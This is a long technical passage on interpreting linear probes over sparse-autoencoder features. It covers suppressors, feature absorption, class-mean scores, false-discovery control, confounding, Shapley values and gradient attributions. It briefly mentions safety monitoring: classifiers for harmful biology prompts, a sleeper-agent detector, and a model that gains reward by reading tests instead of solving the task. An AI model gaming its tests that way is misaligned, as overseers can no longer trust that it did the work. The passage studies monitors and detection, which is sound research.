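Evidence from inside neural networks also favours patterns. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added timestamps to some skin-lesion images and brightened some X-rays of hands, then used pairs of images with and without each change to find the concept's true direction in an image classifier's activations. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, patterns aligned with this direction better than the weights of a linear classifier did, although the weights separated the two groups better. Rescaling the activations improved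 the weights' alignment, but patterns still aligned better. So the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one the network uses to represent it.

Non-linear classifiers are harder to interpret. Gjølbye and colleagues approximate such a classifier by a linear one around a single input, then compute a pattern from training examples near that input. In their test case, the label is positive when two hidden signals have the same sign, and a third feature contains only the distractor. Standard methods assign importance to the third feature, while the local pattern gives it a score close to zero. The method needs enough training examples near the input, a requirement that is hard to meet with thousands of features.

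The same test case supports an objection to using single-feature association as a criterion. *cc-Shapley (2026)* argues that interactions can create information that no feature has on its own. Neither hidden signal alone predicts the label, so a rule that counts only features associated with the label would reject all three features, although the first two together contain real evidence. This matters for non-linear probes such as the one on Gemini. A linear probe adds up its features, so it cannot use such an interaction unless one of the SAE features already encodes it.

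### Duplicates, splitting and absorption

Suppressors can look important despite being uninformative, and an informative feature can look unimportant if it has a duplicate. If one of two near-duplicates fits slightly better, perhaps because it fires on three more dissatisfied reviews out of 300, L1 regularization tends to give it all the weight. In another sample, the weight may go to the other feature.

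An L2 penalty instead spreads the weight across correlated features. Ten near-copies of a feature may each get a weight of 0.4 and rank low, although together they move the logit as much as one feature with a weight of 4.

Feature splitting creates such groups, for example by replacing a general complaint feature with separate features for cold, salty and undercooked food. Some of these fire together, but others fire on different reviews and are hardly correlated.

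**Feature absorption** is a less obvious problem, where a general feature stays at zero on some inputs because a more specific feature activates in its place. Suppose a review complains about soup. The SAE could represent this with one feature for complaints and one for soup, each with a value of 1. If their decoder directions are perpendicular, the penalty on feature values is 2. A single feature for soup complaints, with a direction halfway between them, gives the same reconstruction with a value of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the single feature, and the general complaint feature stays at zero for this review.

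A probe must then give the soup-complaint feature a separate weight. Someone reading the weights might conclude that the probe reacts to soup, when it reacts to complaints about soup. The general complaint feature's weight describes only the remaining complaints. The two features' decoder directions reveal the connection, with a cosine of about 0.71 in this example, but correlations do not, because the features rarely fire together.

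### Comparing variants

One probe's weights do not reveal which of them depend on arbitrary fitting choices. Comparing variants does, but only if all of them use the same SAE dictionary. Penalties, pooling rules and preselection rules can then share one table. Variants on different layers or with retrained SAEs need separate tables. The comparison can proceed as follows:

1. Keep only the variants whose validation AUROC is close to the best, such as within 0.01.
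2. Enter the standardised weights in a table with one row per feature and one column per variant. Divide each column by the standard deviation of that variant's logit.
3. For each feature, check whether all non-zero weights have the same sign, and record the range from the smallest to the largest weight.
4. For each pair of variants, compute the rank correlation of the absolute weights, which is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.
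5. Group features that are strongly correlated or have similar decoder directions, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the groups.

The division in step 2 is necessary because weaker penalties allow larger weights. *Probing the Probes (2025)* reports an extreme case, in which logistic regression with no penalty perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts tested. When the classes can be separated perfectly, the weights can keep growing during training, but their direction approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. The relative sizes of the weights are therefore comparable even if their overall scale differs.

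For step 4, it helps to use only features that rank among the top 50 or so in at least one of the two variants. Otherwise thousands of features with zero or tiny weights dominate the result. For step 5, a group's score is the standard deviation of its total contribution to the logit, divided by the standard deviation of the logit. If the features rise and fall together, the score is close to the sum of their standardised weights.

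The following table uses invented numbers for the restaurant example:

| Feature | L1, maximum pooling | L2, maximum pooling | L2, mean pooling | Sign | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about food | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Positive | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Complaint about cold food | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Positive where non-zero | 0 to 0.5 |
| Both complaint features as a group | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Positive | 0.9 to 1.0 |
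| Review length | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | Negative where non-zero | −0.4 to 0 |
| Visit date | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Mixed | −0.1 to 0.1 |

The weights of the two complaint features vary a lot across variants, but their combined weight barely changes. Between the first two variants, the rank correlation of the weights is 0.63 for the four separate features and 1 after grouping, so the apparent disagreement came entirely from the duplicates.

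The difference in review length's weight between the two pooling methods is real. Under maximum pooling, longer reviews have more chances to reach a high complaint value, and the probe corrects for this. Mean pooling already divides by the number of tokens, so the correction is unnecessary. The visit date's weight is small and its sign is unstable, so we should not interpret it. A column with each feature's covariance with the logit would help identify review length as a suppressor, because its steady negative weight under maximum pooling is not enough to show this.

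### Importance across near-equal models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici studied the same problem in general form in 2019. They measure a model's reliance on a feature by shuffling that feature's values and seeing how much the model's loss changes, as Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. Fisher and colleagues consider all models of a given class that predict almost as well as the best one, and report the smallest and largest reliance among them.

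If the smallest value is well above zero, every good model needs the feature. If the largest is close to zero, no good model relies on it much. Duplicate features give a wide range. In the earlier example of cold food and slow service, any non-negative weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 4 gave the same logits on the reviews considered. Each feature could therefore contribute anything from 0 to 4, although their total contribution was always 4. Ranges for single features do not show this trade-off, which is another reason to score features in groups.

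A table of a few variants covers only a small part of the set of good models, so the true range of a feature's importance may be much wider than the table shows. A feature with a high minimum importance also doesn't necessarily carry information about the label. In tests by Wilming and colleagues on synthetic images, shuffling-based scores gave substantial importance to suppressor pixels, which carry no such information on their own. The scores separated these pixels poorly from informative ones, with an AUROC of around 0.6 even when the signal was strong.

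Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, extend this work to the training of the underlying model. A model that solves a programming task and one that reads the tests may earn the same reward while relying on different concepts. In that case, the training objective alone favors neither model.

### Anthropic's feature classifier

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), an early study at Anthropic, shows what a person can learn from reading probe weights. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They described the results as preliminary, comparable to something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

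The researchers used activations from the middle layer of two language models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3 Sonnet. The classifiers on SAE features used an L1 penalty, and those on raw activations used an L2 penalty. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic datasets and one called "human". Adding biology text to the SAEs' training data improved the classifiers on every dataset except the human one.

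Pooling made a large difference. On the synthetic datasets, feature classifiers with maximum pooling matched or slightly beat classifiers trained on raw activations. On the human dataset, last-token pooling worked better. Bricken and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested overfitting, because maximum pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt. Formatting also needed to be consistent, so if the language model was trained on text with human and assistant labels, the training data for both the SAE and the classifier needed them too.

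On the data translated into other languages and encodings, the feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that raw activations tended to do better in their tests on changed data, so the feature classifier's advantage may depend on the task or on the extra biology text.

A classifier trained only on the reconstruction error performed about as well as one trained on the features or on the full activations, which complicates any attempt to explain a raw-activation probe through features. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate this further, but suspected that the L1 penalty in SAE training makes feature values too small and leaves part of each feature in the error. If they are right, induced weights would understate the features' contributions, and the missing part would appear in the error term.

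The most useful finding came from a feature with a large negative weight, which pushed the classifier towards "harmless". The texts that activated it contained instructions for formatting academic publications. In three of the synthetic datasets, the feature was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts, most of them harmless. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data that had nothing to do with whether a request was dangerous.

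This feature carried label information in the synthetic data, so it was not a suppressor, and an activation pattern or a difference of means would probably have ranked it highly as well. None of these scores distinguishes a spurious cue from a legitimate one. The researchers noticed the problem because they could see which cue the feature responded to and judge that cue irrelevant.

They then set the feature to zero in all examples and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but stayed about the same on the human one, which suggests that several synthetic datasets shared a flaw. Retraining lets other features compensate, so the drop measures how hard the feature is to replace and may understate how much the original classifier relied on it. Inputs that carried the feature did mislead the original classifier, and also the one trained on raw activations,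 so inspecting the feature weights had revealed a weakness in a probe that nobody could inspect directly.

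## Comparing class means and other single-feature scores

A probe weight depends on the penalty and on every other feature in the table. We can avoid both dependencies by comparing the two classes on one feature at a time. These scores miss suppressors, and different scores can give conflicting results, especially for features that rarely fire.

### Definitions

If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are a feature's averages over the positive and negative examples, its difference of means is

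Δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

**Cohen's d** removes the feature's units by dividing Δ by the pooled standard deviation, which is the typical spread within a class. With n⁺ positive and n⁻ negative examples, and standard deviations s⁺ and s⁻ in the two classes, the formula is

d = Δ / √( ((n⁺ − 1)(s⁺)² + (n⁻ − 1)(s⁻)²) / (n⁺ + n⁻ − 2) )

For two classes, the F-statistic equals d² times n⁺n⁻/(n⁺ + n⁻). F and d therefore rank features the same way if we ignore the sign of d, but F grows with the number of examples and d does not.

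The AUROC of a single feature depends only on the order of its values, with ties counted as half. The Mann-Whitney **rank test** checks whether an AUROC this far from 0.5 could easily arise by chance if the feature had the same distribution in both classes. Its statistic, U, is the AUROC multiplied by the number of positive-negative pairs.

Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about the label are removed by knowing the feature's value. It can detect differences between classes even when the feature's average is the same in each. Estimating it for continuous values takes more data and computing time, so some researchers record only whether the feature fires.

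### From class means to probe weights

If the label y is 1 for positive and 0 for negative examples, and a share π of the examples is positive, a feature's covariance with the label is

Cov(z, y) = π(1 − π)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The average of z times y is πμ⁺, and the product of their averages is π(πμ⁺ + (1 − π)μ⁻). Subtracting the second from the first gives the covariance, π(1 − π)(μ⁺ − μ⁻). The factor π(1 − π) is the same for every feature, so ranking features by difference of means is the same as ranking them by covariance with the label.

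Linear discriminant analysis turns these differences into weights. It assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution in each class, with the same covariance matrix Σ in both. The best weights are then proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

where Δ now lists the differences for all features. Suppose that the complaint feature is 1 higher on average in dissatisfied reviews and that review length does not differ, so Δ = (1, 0). If their variances within each class are 5 and 4 and their covariance is 4, the weights are (1, −1). The inverse covariance thus gives length a weight even though its difference of means is zero. Multiplying the weights by Σ recovers Δ, so for this classifier the activation pattern and the difference of means rank features identically.

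If the features are uncorrelated within each class, each weight is the feature's class-mean difference divided by its variance. If the variances are also equal, the weights are proportional to Δ. But with 12,000 features and 300 examples, the estimated Σ has no inverse. Researchers have to stabilise it, for example by adding a constant to its diagonal, which requires a choice similar to setting the penalty's strength.

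### Why the scores disagree on sparse features

An SAE feature's average value depends on how often and how strongly it fires. Suppose feature A fires on 30% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones, with an average value of 2 when active. Feature B fires on 1% of positive examples and 0.1% of negative ones, with an average value of 50 when active. Such different firing rates are plausible. The artificial features in *SynthSAEBench* have firing probabilities from 0.05% to 40%.

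Feature A's class means are 0.6 and 0.2, a difference of 0.40. Feature B's are 0.5 and 0.05, a difference of 0.45. To compute A's AUROC, we pair a random positive example with a random negative one. Only the positive example activates the feature in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of pairs, and only the negative one does in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. The other 66% each count as half on average, provided that the active values have the same distribution in both classes. The AUROC is therefore 0.27 + 0.33 = 0.60. Under the same condition, the AUROC of any feature is 0.5 plus half the gap in firing rates, which gives 0.5045 for B.

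The table adds other scores, assuming equally large classes and active values of exactly 2 and 50.

| Score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Cohen's d | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.5045 |
| Mutual information between firing and label | 0.047 bits | 0.003 bits |
| Share of positives among examples where it fires | 75% | 91% |

The difference of means ranks B first because it multiplies the gap in firing rates by the firing strength, and 0.009 × 50 is more than 0.2 × 2. The AUROC ignores strength, and almost 99% of pairs are ties because B is zero for both examples. If B fired at 500 instead of 50, its difference of means would grow tenfold but its AUROC would stay the same. A formula that gives no credit for ties would give A an AUROC of 0.285, so it is worth checking how the software handles them.

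A is much better for sorting a whole dataset, but B is stronger evidence on the few inputs where it fires, which may matter more for a monitor. However, B's class-mean difference is hard to estimate. In a table with 150 positive examples, B fires on 1.5 of them on average and has a 22% chance of firing on none. Each firing adds 0.33 to the difference.

We can split any difference of means into a part due to firing rate and a part due to strength. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the firing rates in the two classes, and m⁺ and m⁻ the average values when active, then

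Δ = (p⁺ − p⁻)(m⁺ + m⁻)/2 + (m⁺ − m⁻)(p⁺ + p⁻)/2

For A and B, the second term is zero. A third feature might fire on 20% of both classes, always with a value of 4 on positive examples and 2 on negative ones. Its difference is also 0.40, but all of it comes from how strongly the feature fires. Its AUROC is 0.52, and a score based only on whether it fires would miss the difference.

### How the ranking rules compare

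Before SAEs became common, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared rules for ranking neurons, the individual entries of a layer's internal vector. The comparison covered seven language models and over 100 binary properties of text, such as its programming language. For each rule, the researchers kept the highest-ranked neurons and refitted a probe on those alone. The table gives average F1 scores on held-out data.

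| Ranking rule | Best neuron | Best eight neurons | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Size of L1 probe weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |

Probe weights were the worst of the four real rules for choosing one neuron and the best for choosing eight. This is probably because single-feature scores can select eight neurons that carry the same information, while a jointly fitted probe gains little from duplicates.

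The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Gurnee and colleagues, to save computing time, first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means. They therefore compared the rules only on neurons that already scored highly on one of them. This filtering may also explain why random neurons did so well. Neurons also tend to be less sparse than SAE features, so cases like feature B should be rarer among neurons.

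A later benchmark tested the difference of means on whole activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features and had a language model write texts with each concept. For each one, they used 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some negative test examples were deliberately hard, because they used a related word in a different sense. The difference-of-means detector works like the sleeper-agent detector, by projecting new activations onto the difference between the class averages. Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, the AUROCs were as follows:

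| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means on raw activations | 0.942 |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 0.940 |
| SAE feature with the highest training AUROC | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature whose published description is the concept | 0.695 |

The difference of means and a trained probe showed no significant difference in performance. Both used the whole activation, so the result does not show that a single feature's difference of means is a good score. The two SAE rows provide a more relevant comparison, in which choosing a feature by its AUROC on labelled examples worked far better than choosing one by its description.

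*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied the same AUROC rule to a different kind of dictionary, built from about a thousandth as much text. This dictionary reached 0.937 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.911 for the best SAE feature. Wu and colleagues reported a slightly higher score, 0.946, for the difference of means at that layer.

Wu and colleagues also found that SAE features steered the models poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their work a partial rebuttal. They matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, based on the share of a post's tokens on which a feature fires. They scored each match by the F1 it would have if only 0.1% of posts had the tag. In a balanced dataset, this means counting each false positive 999 times. If any firing counts as a positive prediction, feature B from the earlier example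 scores 0.010 and A scores 0.006, so the rare but precise feature ranks higher.

Features selected this way steered Gemma-2-9B almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but not as well as a prompt. The comparison favors SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, while the benchmark's concepts were fixed in advance. They did not repeat the detection test, so their results don't change its ranking of methods.

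### Plotting the differences

A sorted list of class-mean differences does not show whether a feature is rare, noisy or redundant. Each of the following plots has one point per feature and helps identify some of these properties.

| Plot | What to look for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in positives against mean in negatives | Distance from the diagonal, where the means are equal | Spread within each class, and whether a high mean comes from frequent or strong firing |
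| Difference of means against firing rate | Large differences at very low rates, which may rest on a few examples | Whether the two classes differ in firing rate or in strength |
| Difference of means with an interval | Whether the interval includes zero | The number of features that the researcher looked at before choosing this one |
| Any of these, with colour for probe weight | Large differences without a weight, and weights without a difference | Correlations that would identify duplicates and suppressors |

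The first two plots need logarithmic axes because most features lie close to zero. But a logarithmic axis cannot show a mean of exactly zero, so features that fire in only one class, which may be the most interesting ones, disappear unless the software puts them at the edge.

To compute an interval for the difference in class means, we can repeatedly draw a new dataset from the old one with replacement, recalculate the difference each time, and keep the middle 95% of the results. We should draw whole groups of related examples. If 300 reviews come from 30 restaurants, each draw should pick 30 restaurants and include all their reviews. Drawing single reviews treats ten complaints about the same kitchen as independent, which makes the interval too narrow.

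*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this method to compare two SAEs on 113 classification tasks in 60 families of related concepts. Drawing whole families 10,000 times gave an average AUROC difference of −0.0039, with an interval from −0.0069 to −0.0012. The interval excludes zero, yet 29 of the 60 families had a positive difference. An interval for an average does not show how mixed the individual results are, so it can also hide that a feature separates the classes well in some restaurants and backwards in others.

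### Testing thousands of features

Suppose we apply the rank test to 12,288 features and call a feature significant if its p-value is below 5%. Even if no feature is related to the label, we should expect about 12,288 × 0.05 = 614 significant results.

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here sets the limit at about 0.000004. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it can miss many real differences. The **Benjamini-Hochberg procedure** instead limits the **false discovery rate**, which is the expected share of false positives among the features we select. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends it for exploratory work, where a few false leads are acceptable. It has four steps:

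1. Choose the acceptable false discovery rate q, such as 5%.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the p-value at rank k with kq/m.
4. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within this limit, and select every feature up to that rank.

With ten features and q = 5%, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.011, 0.014, 0.019 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05, the fourth is the largest p-value within its limit. We therefore select the first four features, including the second, even though its p-value is above its limit. Bonferroni would select only the first.

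The basic guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive correlation. A stricter version covers any correlation but divides every limit by about 10 when there are 12,288 features. Removing features that never fire leaves fewer tests to correct for, and it is safe if the removal rule ignores the labels. If a feature fires on only two of 300 examples, both belong to the same class about half the time by chance, so the feature can't reach significance in any test. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features.

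A small p-value also does not mean a large difference, because with enough examples even a tiny difference becomes significant. Features at the top of a ranking are partly there by luck, so their differences tend to shrink in new data. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for candidate features in 7% of a million simulated particle detections and tested them on a separate 6%. They also compared events matched on nuisance variables and repeated the analysis with separately trained SAEs.

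### Differences that come from something else

Matching matters because no correction for multiple testing removes **confounding**, where the classes differ in something besides the label. Suppose 70% of dissatisfied reviews are long, but only 30% of satisfied ones are. A feature fires on 40% of long reviews and 10% of short ones, whatever the rating. So it fires on 31% of dissatisfied reviews and 19% of satisfied ones. This difference is real, and more data will make it more statistically significant. But it disappears if we compare long reviews with long ones and short with short.

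The choice of negative examples determines which confounders are present. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that detects politicians. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general scores well. If they are names of people who are not politicians, a neuron that responds to anything political scores well.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found this problem in research on reasoning. Earlier studies had compared step-by-step solutions with other text and described the features that differed most as reasoning features. But such solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "let". Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's d, using 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts for each comparison. For each of the top 100 features, they inserted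 a few of the words that activated it most into the ordinary texts.

In their main experiments, adding a few words that contain no reasoning raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the selected features. These figures count effects as small as a Cohen's d of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.8, the range is still 23% to 66%.

In one model, the result did not depend on the ranking rule. Ma and colleagues repeated the selection there, ranking features by AUROC and by the ratio of firing rates. They required every feature to pass a rank test with Bonferroni correction and to have an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a Cohen's d of at least 0.3. The inserted words still activated 95 and 96 of the 100 features under the two rules. The tests correctly showed that these features differ between the two sets of texts, but they did not show why.

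For features that did not respond to inserted words, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. It found such counterexamples for all 248 features tested and classified none of the features as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic style.

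This second test is very hard to pass, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and even a feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly could fail. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some features may respond to both wording and reasoning, and that reasoning may be spread over many features. Their evidence is strongest against calling a single feature a reasoning feature on the basis of its class difference.

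They also give a theoretical reason to expect the problem. Suppose that reasoning texts always contain a cue of strength 3 in one direction, and content of the same total strength spread over 100 directions, with 0.3 in each. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.5 from every value and sets values below 0.5 to zero, the cue is reduced to 2.5 and the content is removed entirely. Real SAE training is more complicated, but the example shows how an SAE can lose the variable part of a behaviour and keep the words that accompany it.

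*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) suggests that the choice of SAE affects how serious the problem is. One of its tests removes the telltale words from a passage but keeps the reasoning. For backtracking, where a solution abandons one approach and tries another, features from two SAEs trained on single tokens detected fewer than 5% of these passages. A feature from an SAE trained on averages over longer chunks of text detected 66%.

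## Attributing a single decision to features

Weights and class means describe a whole dataset. Someone checking one flagged request or one review needs attributions, which show which features produced that result. For a linear probe, attributions are exact once we choose a **baseline**, the set of feature values we compare the input with.

### Contributions to a linear probe's logit

If rⱼ is the baseline value of feature j, the contributions wⱼ(zⱼ − rⱼ) of all features add up to the input's logit minus the baseline's logit, because the constant appears in both logits and cancels.

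Suppose that a probe for dissatisfied guests has a constant of −1 and three features:

| Feature | Weight | Value in this review | Average value | Contribution, zero baseline | Contribution, average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about food | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Review length | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Promise never to return | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | | 1.4 | 0.6 |

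This review has a logit of 0.4, or a probability of 60%. If all three features were zero, the logit would be −1, which is 1.4 lower. If all three had their average values, it would be −0.2, which is 0.6 lower.

A zero baseline shows what the active features added compared with a review in which none of them fires, while an average baseline shows why this review scores higher than a typical one. With the average baseline, length no longer contributes anything because this review's length is typical. The feature for promising never to return is absent from this review, and its absence now lowers the dissatisfaction score because the average review contains a little of that feature. Both columns are correct, but a contribution is hard to interpret unless we also state the baseline.

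Zero is a natural baseline for SAE features because most of them are zero on most inputs. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) justifies this choice by arguing that a sparse feature is non-zero only when part of the activation differs from its mean, whereas zero is an arbitrary value for a neuron. The argument is weaker for a feature that fires on nearly every input. The drawback of an average baseline is that it makes thousands of features slightly active at once, which no real text does, and gives every absent feature a small contribution.

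### Shapley values

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a probe, we reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and fill in those not yet revealed with values from the data. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when we reveal it, across these orders. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, is based on this idea.

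The **marginal** version ignores the known features when filling in the hidden ones. For a linear probe, revealing feature j then replaces its average μⱼ with its actual value zⱼ, which changes the logit by wⱼ(zⱼ − μⱼ) regardless of the order in which features are revealed. The Shapley value is therefore the contribution with an average baseline, which is 1.6, 0 and −1.0 for the three features in the table.

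The **conditional** version fills in hidden features with values that tend to occur with the known ones. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that this version gives the same formula for a linear model if the features are independent. If they are correlated, the results can differ considerably.

Suppose a probe gives a weight of 2 to a feature for complaints about food and 0 to a feature for complaints about cold food. Both features have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both are 1 above average in the review. The marginal values are 2 and 0. For the conditional values, assume a Gaussian distribution. If we reveal the cold-food feature first, we expect the other feature to be 0.8 above average, so the logit rises by 1.6. If we reveal it second, the logit doesn't change. The cold-food feature therefore gets the average of the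 two, 0.8, even though its weight is 0, and the general complaint feature gets the remaining 1.2.

Critics of the conditional version object to giving credit to features the model does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reproduced this effect with health records from 25,535 people. Their linear model of mortality did not use body mass index, but the conditional version still gave it some importance. They reply that this can be useful, because a model may reconstruct a removed sensitive attribute from the remaining features. Critics of the marginal version object that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs, such as a review with many complaints about cold food and none about food. This matters less for a linear probe, whose response to a change in one feature is the same for every input.

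Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of the highest-ranked features with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They also simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted an L1-penalised model. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it spreads credit among correlated genes even if L1 keeps only one of them. Fitting an elastic net instead had a similar effect without conditional values.

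The marginal version thus measures how much the probe relies on each feature, while the conditional version also reflects correlations in the data. But the conditional version still gives suppressors nonzero values. In the earlier example, the probe has a weight of 1 on complaints and −1 on length. A guest who is no more dissatisfied than average might write a long review, with both features 2 above average. The marginal values are then 2 for complaints and −2 for length, and the conditional values, again assuming Gaussian features, are 0.2 and −0.2.

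The marginal version is also far more practical for thousands of SAE features. The exact conditional version requires roughly twice as much computation for each additional feature, and it requires estimating how all the features vary together, which is not possible from 300 examples.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a more basic objection by constructing classifiers for which exact Shapley values are non-zero for features that are irrelevant to a prediction and zero for relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) explains that such irrelevant features are never needed, either to keep the prediction or to change it.

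A linear probe can have a similar problem. If a and b are each 0 or 1 and the logit is 4a + b − 2, the sign of the logit depends only on a, but b still gets a contribution because it changes the logit's size. That contribution is wrong only if we read it as describing the decision. An auditor who cares about the decision should also check whether removing a contribution moves the logit across the threshold. In the restaurant table, setting the food complaint to zero does this, but setting the length to zero does not.

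### Gradients of the underlying model

The output of a language model is not a weighted sum of features, so there is no fixed weight to multiply. Let m(z) be the output as a function of one feature's value z, with the other features at that layer fixed and all later layers recomputed. In the restaurant example, m could be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Thanks" as the first word of the reply. The feature's exact effect relative to a baseline r is m(z) − m(r), which we can find by running the model again with the feature set to r. To avoid a separate run for every feature, we can expand m around z:

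m(r) = m(z) + m′(z)(r − z) + ½m″(z)(r − z)² + …

Dropping the squared term and everything after it leaves the first-order attribution:

m(z) − m(r) ≈ m′(z)(z − r)

The gradient m′(z) takes the place of the probe weight. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to the whole activation, then m′(z) = g·dⱼ, where dⱼ is the feature's decoder direction. This is the induced weight of a probe with weight vector g, except that g depends on the input. One backward pass gives g, and from it we can compute the attributions of all features at that layer.

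With a zero baseline, the formula is called **gradient × activation**. When the baseline r is the feature's value on a second, matched input, the formula is called **attribution patching** because it approximates activation patching, which copies the value from one run of the model into another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", where the output is the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is".

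Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron values in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Exact patching needs a separate run for each value, while attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them.

The gradient alone and the gradient times the change measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments whose final value is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next euro should go into the second investment. But if someone has put 1,000 euros into the first and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 euros of the final value and the second for 100. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the gradient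 alone "sensitivity" and the gradient times the change "saliency".

In the restaurant table, the promise never to return has the largest weight, so adding such a promise could easily change the decision. It did not raise this review's logit because the review contains no such promise. Gradients are therefore better for finding features to steer with, and attributions are better for finding which features contributed to an output the model has already produced. Neither can be computed from recorded activations and outputs alone. Guo and colleagues prove that two models can match on all such data and still have different average gradients.

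### Where the first-order formula fails

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats a standard example of saturation. A function equals x between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the attribution is also zero. Using the gradient at a point on the slope can instead give an estimate that is too large. At x = 0.5 the gradient is 1, so multiplying it by the change in x predicts that raising x to 2 adds 1.5 to the output, but the true increase is 0.5.

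*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced **integrated gradients**, which replace the gradient at the input with the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. The attributions of all features also add up to the total change in output.

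Even when attributions add up to the output, each one may not equal the effect of removing its feature. Suppose the output is z₁z₂ and both features equal 1. The output is then 1, and setting either feature to zero lowers it by 1, so the two removal effects add up to 2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline give each feature 0.5. If we instead vary one feature at a time along the path and keep the other at 1, integrated gradients give each feature its full removal effect of 1, but the scores then add up to 2 instead of 1.

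Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching estimated the effects of SAE features well in most of the small model Pythia-70M but underestimated them in the earliest layers. Averaging the gradient over ten points on the path made the estimates for those layers much more accurate.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation in the model's attention, which they fix by recomputing the attention weights exactly before applying the linear approximation. The other is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. To find such components, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and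 average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

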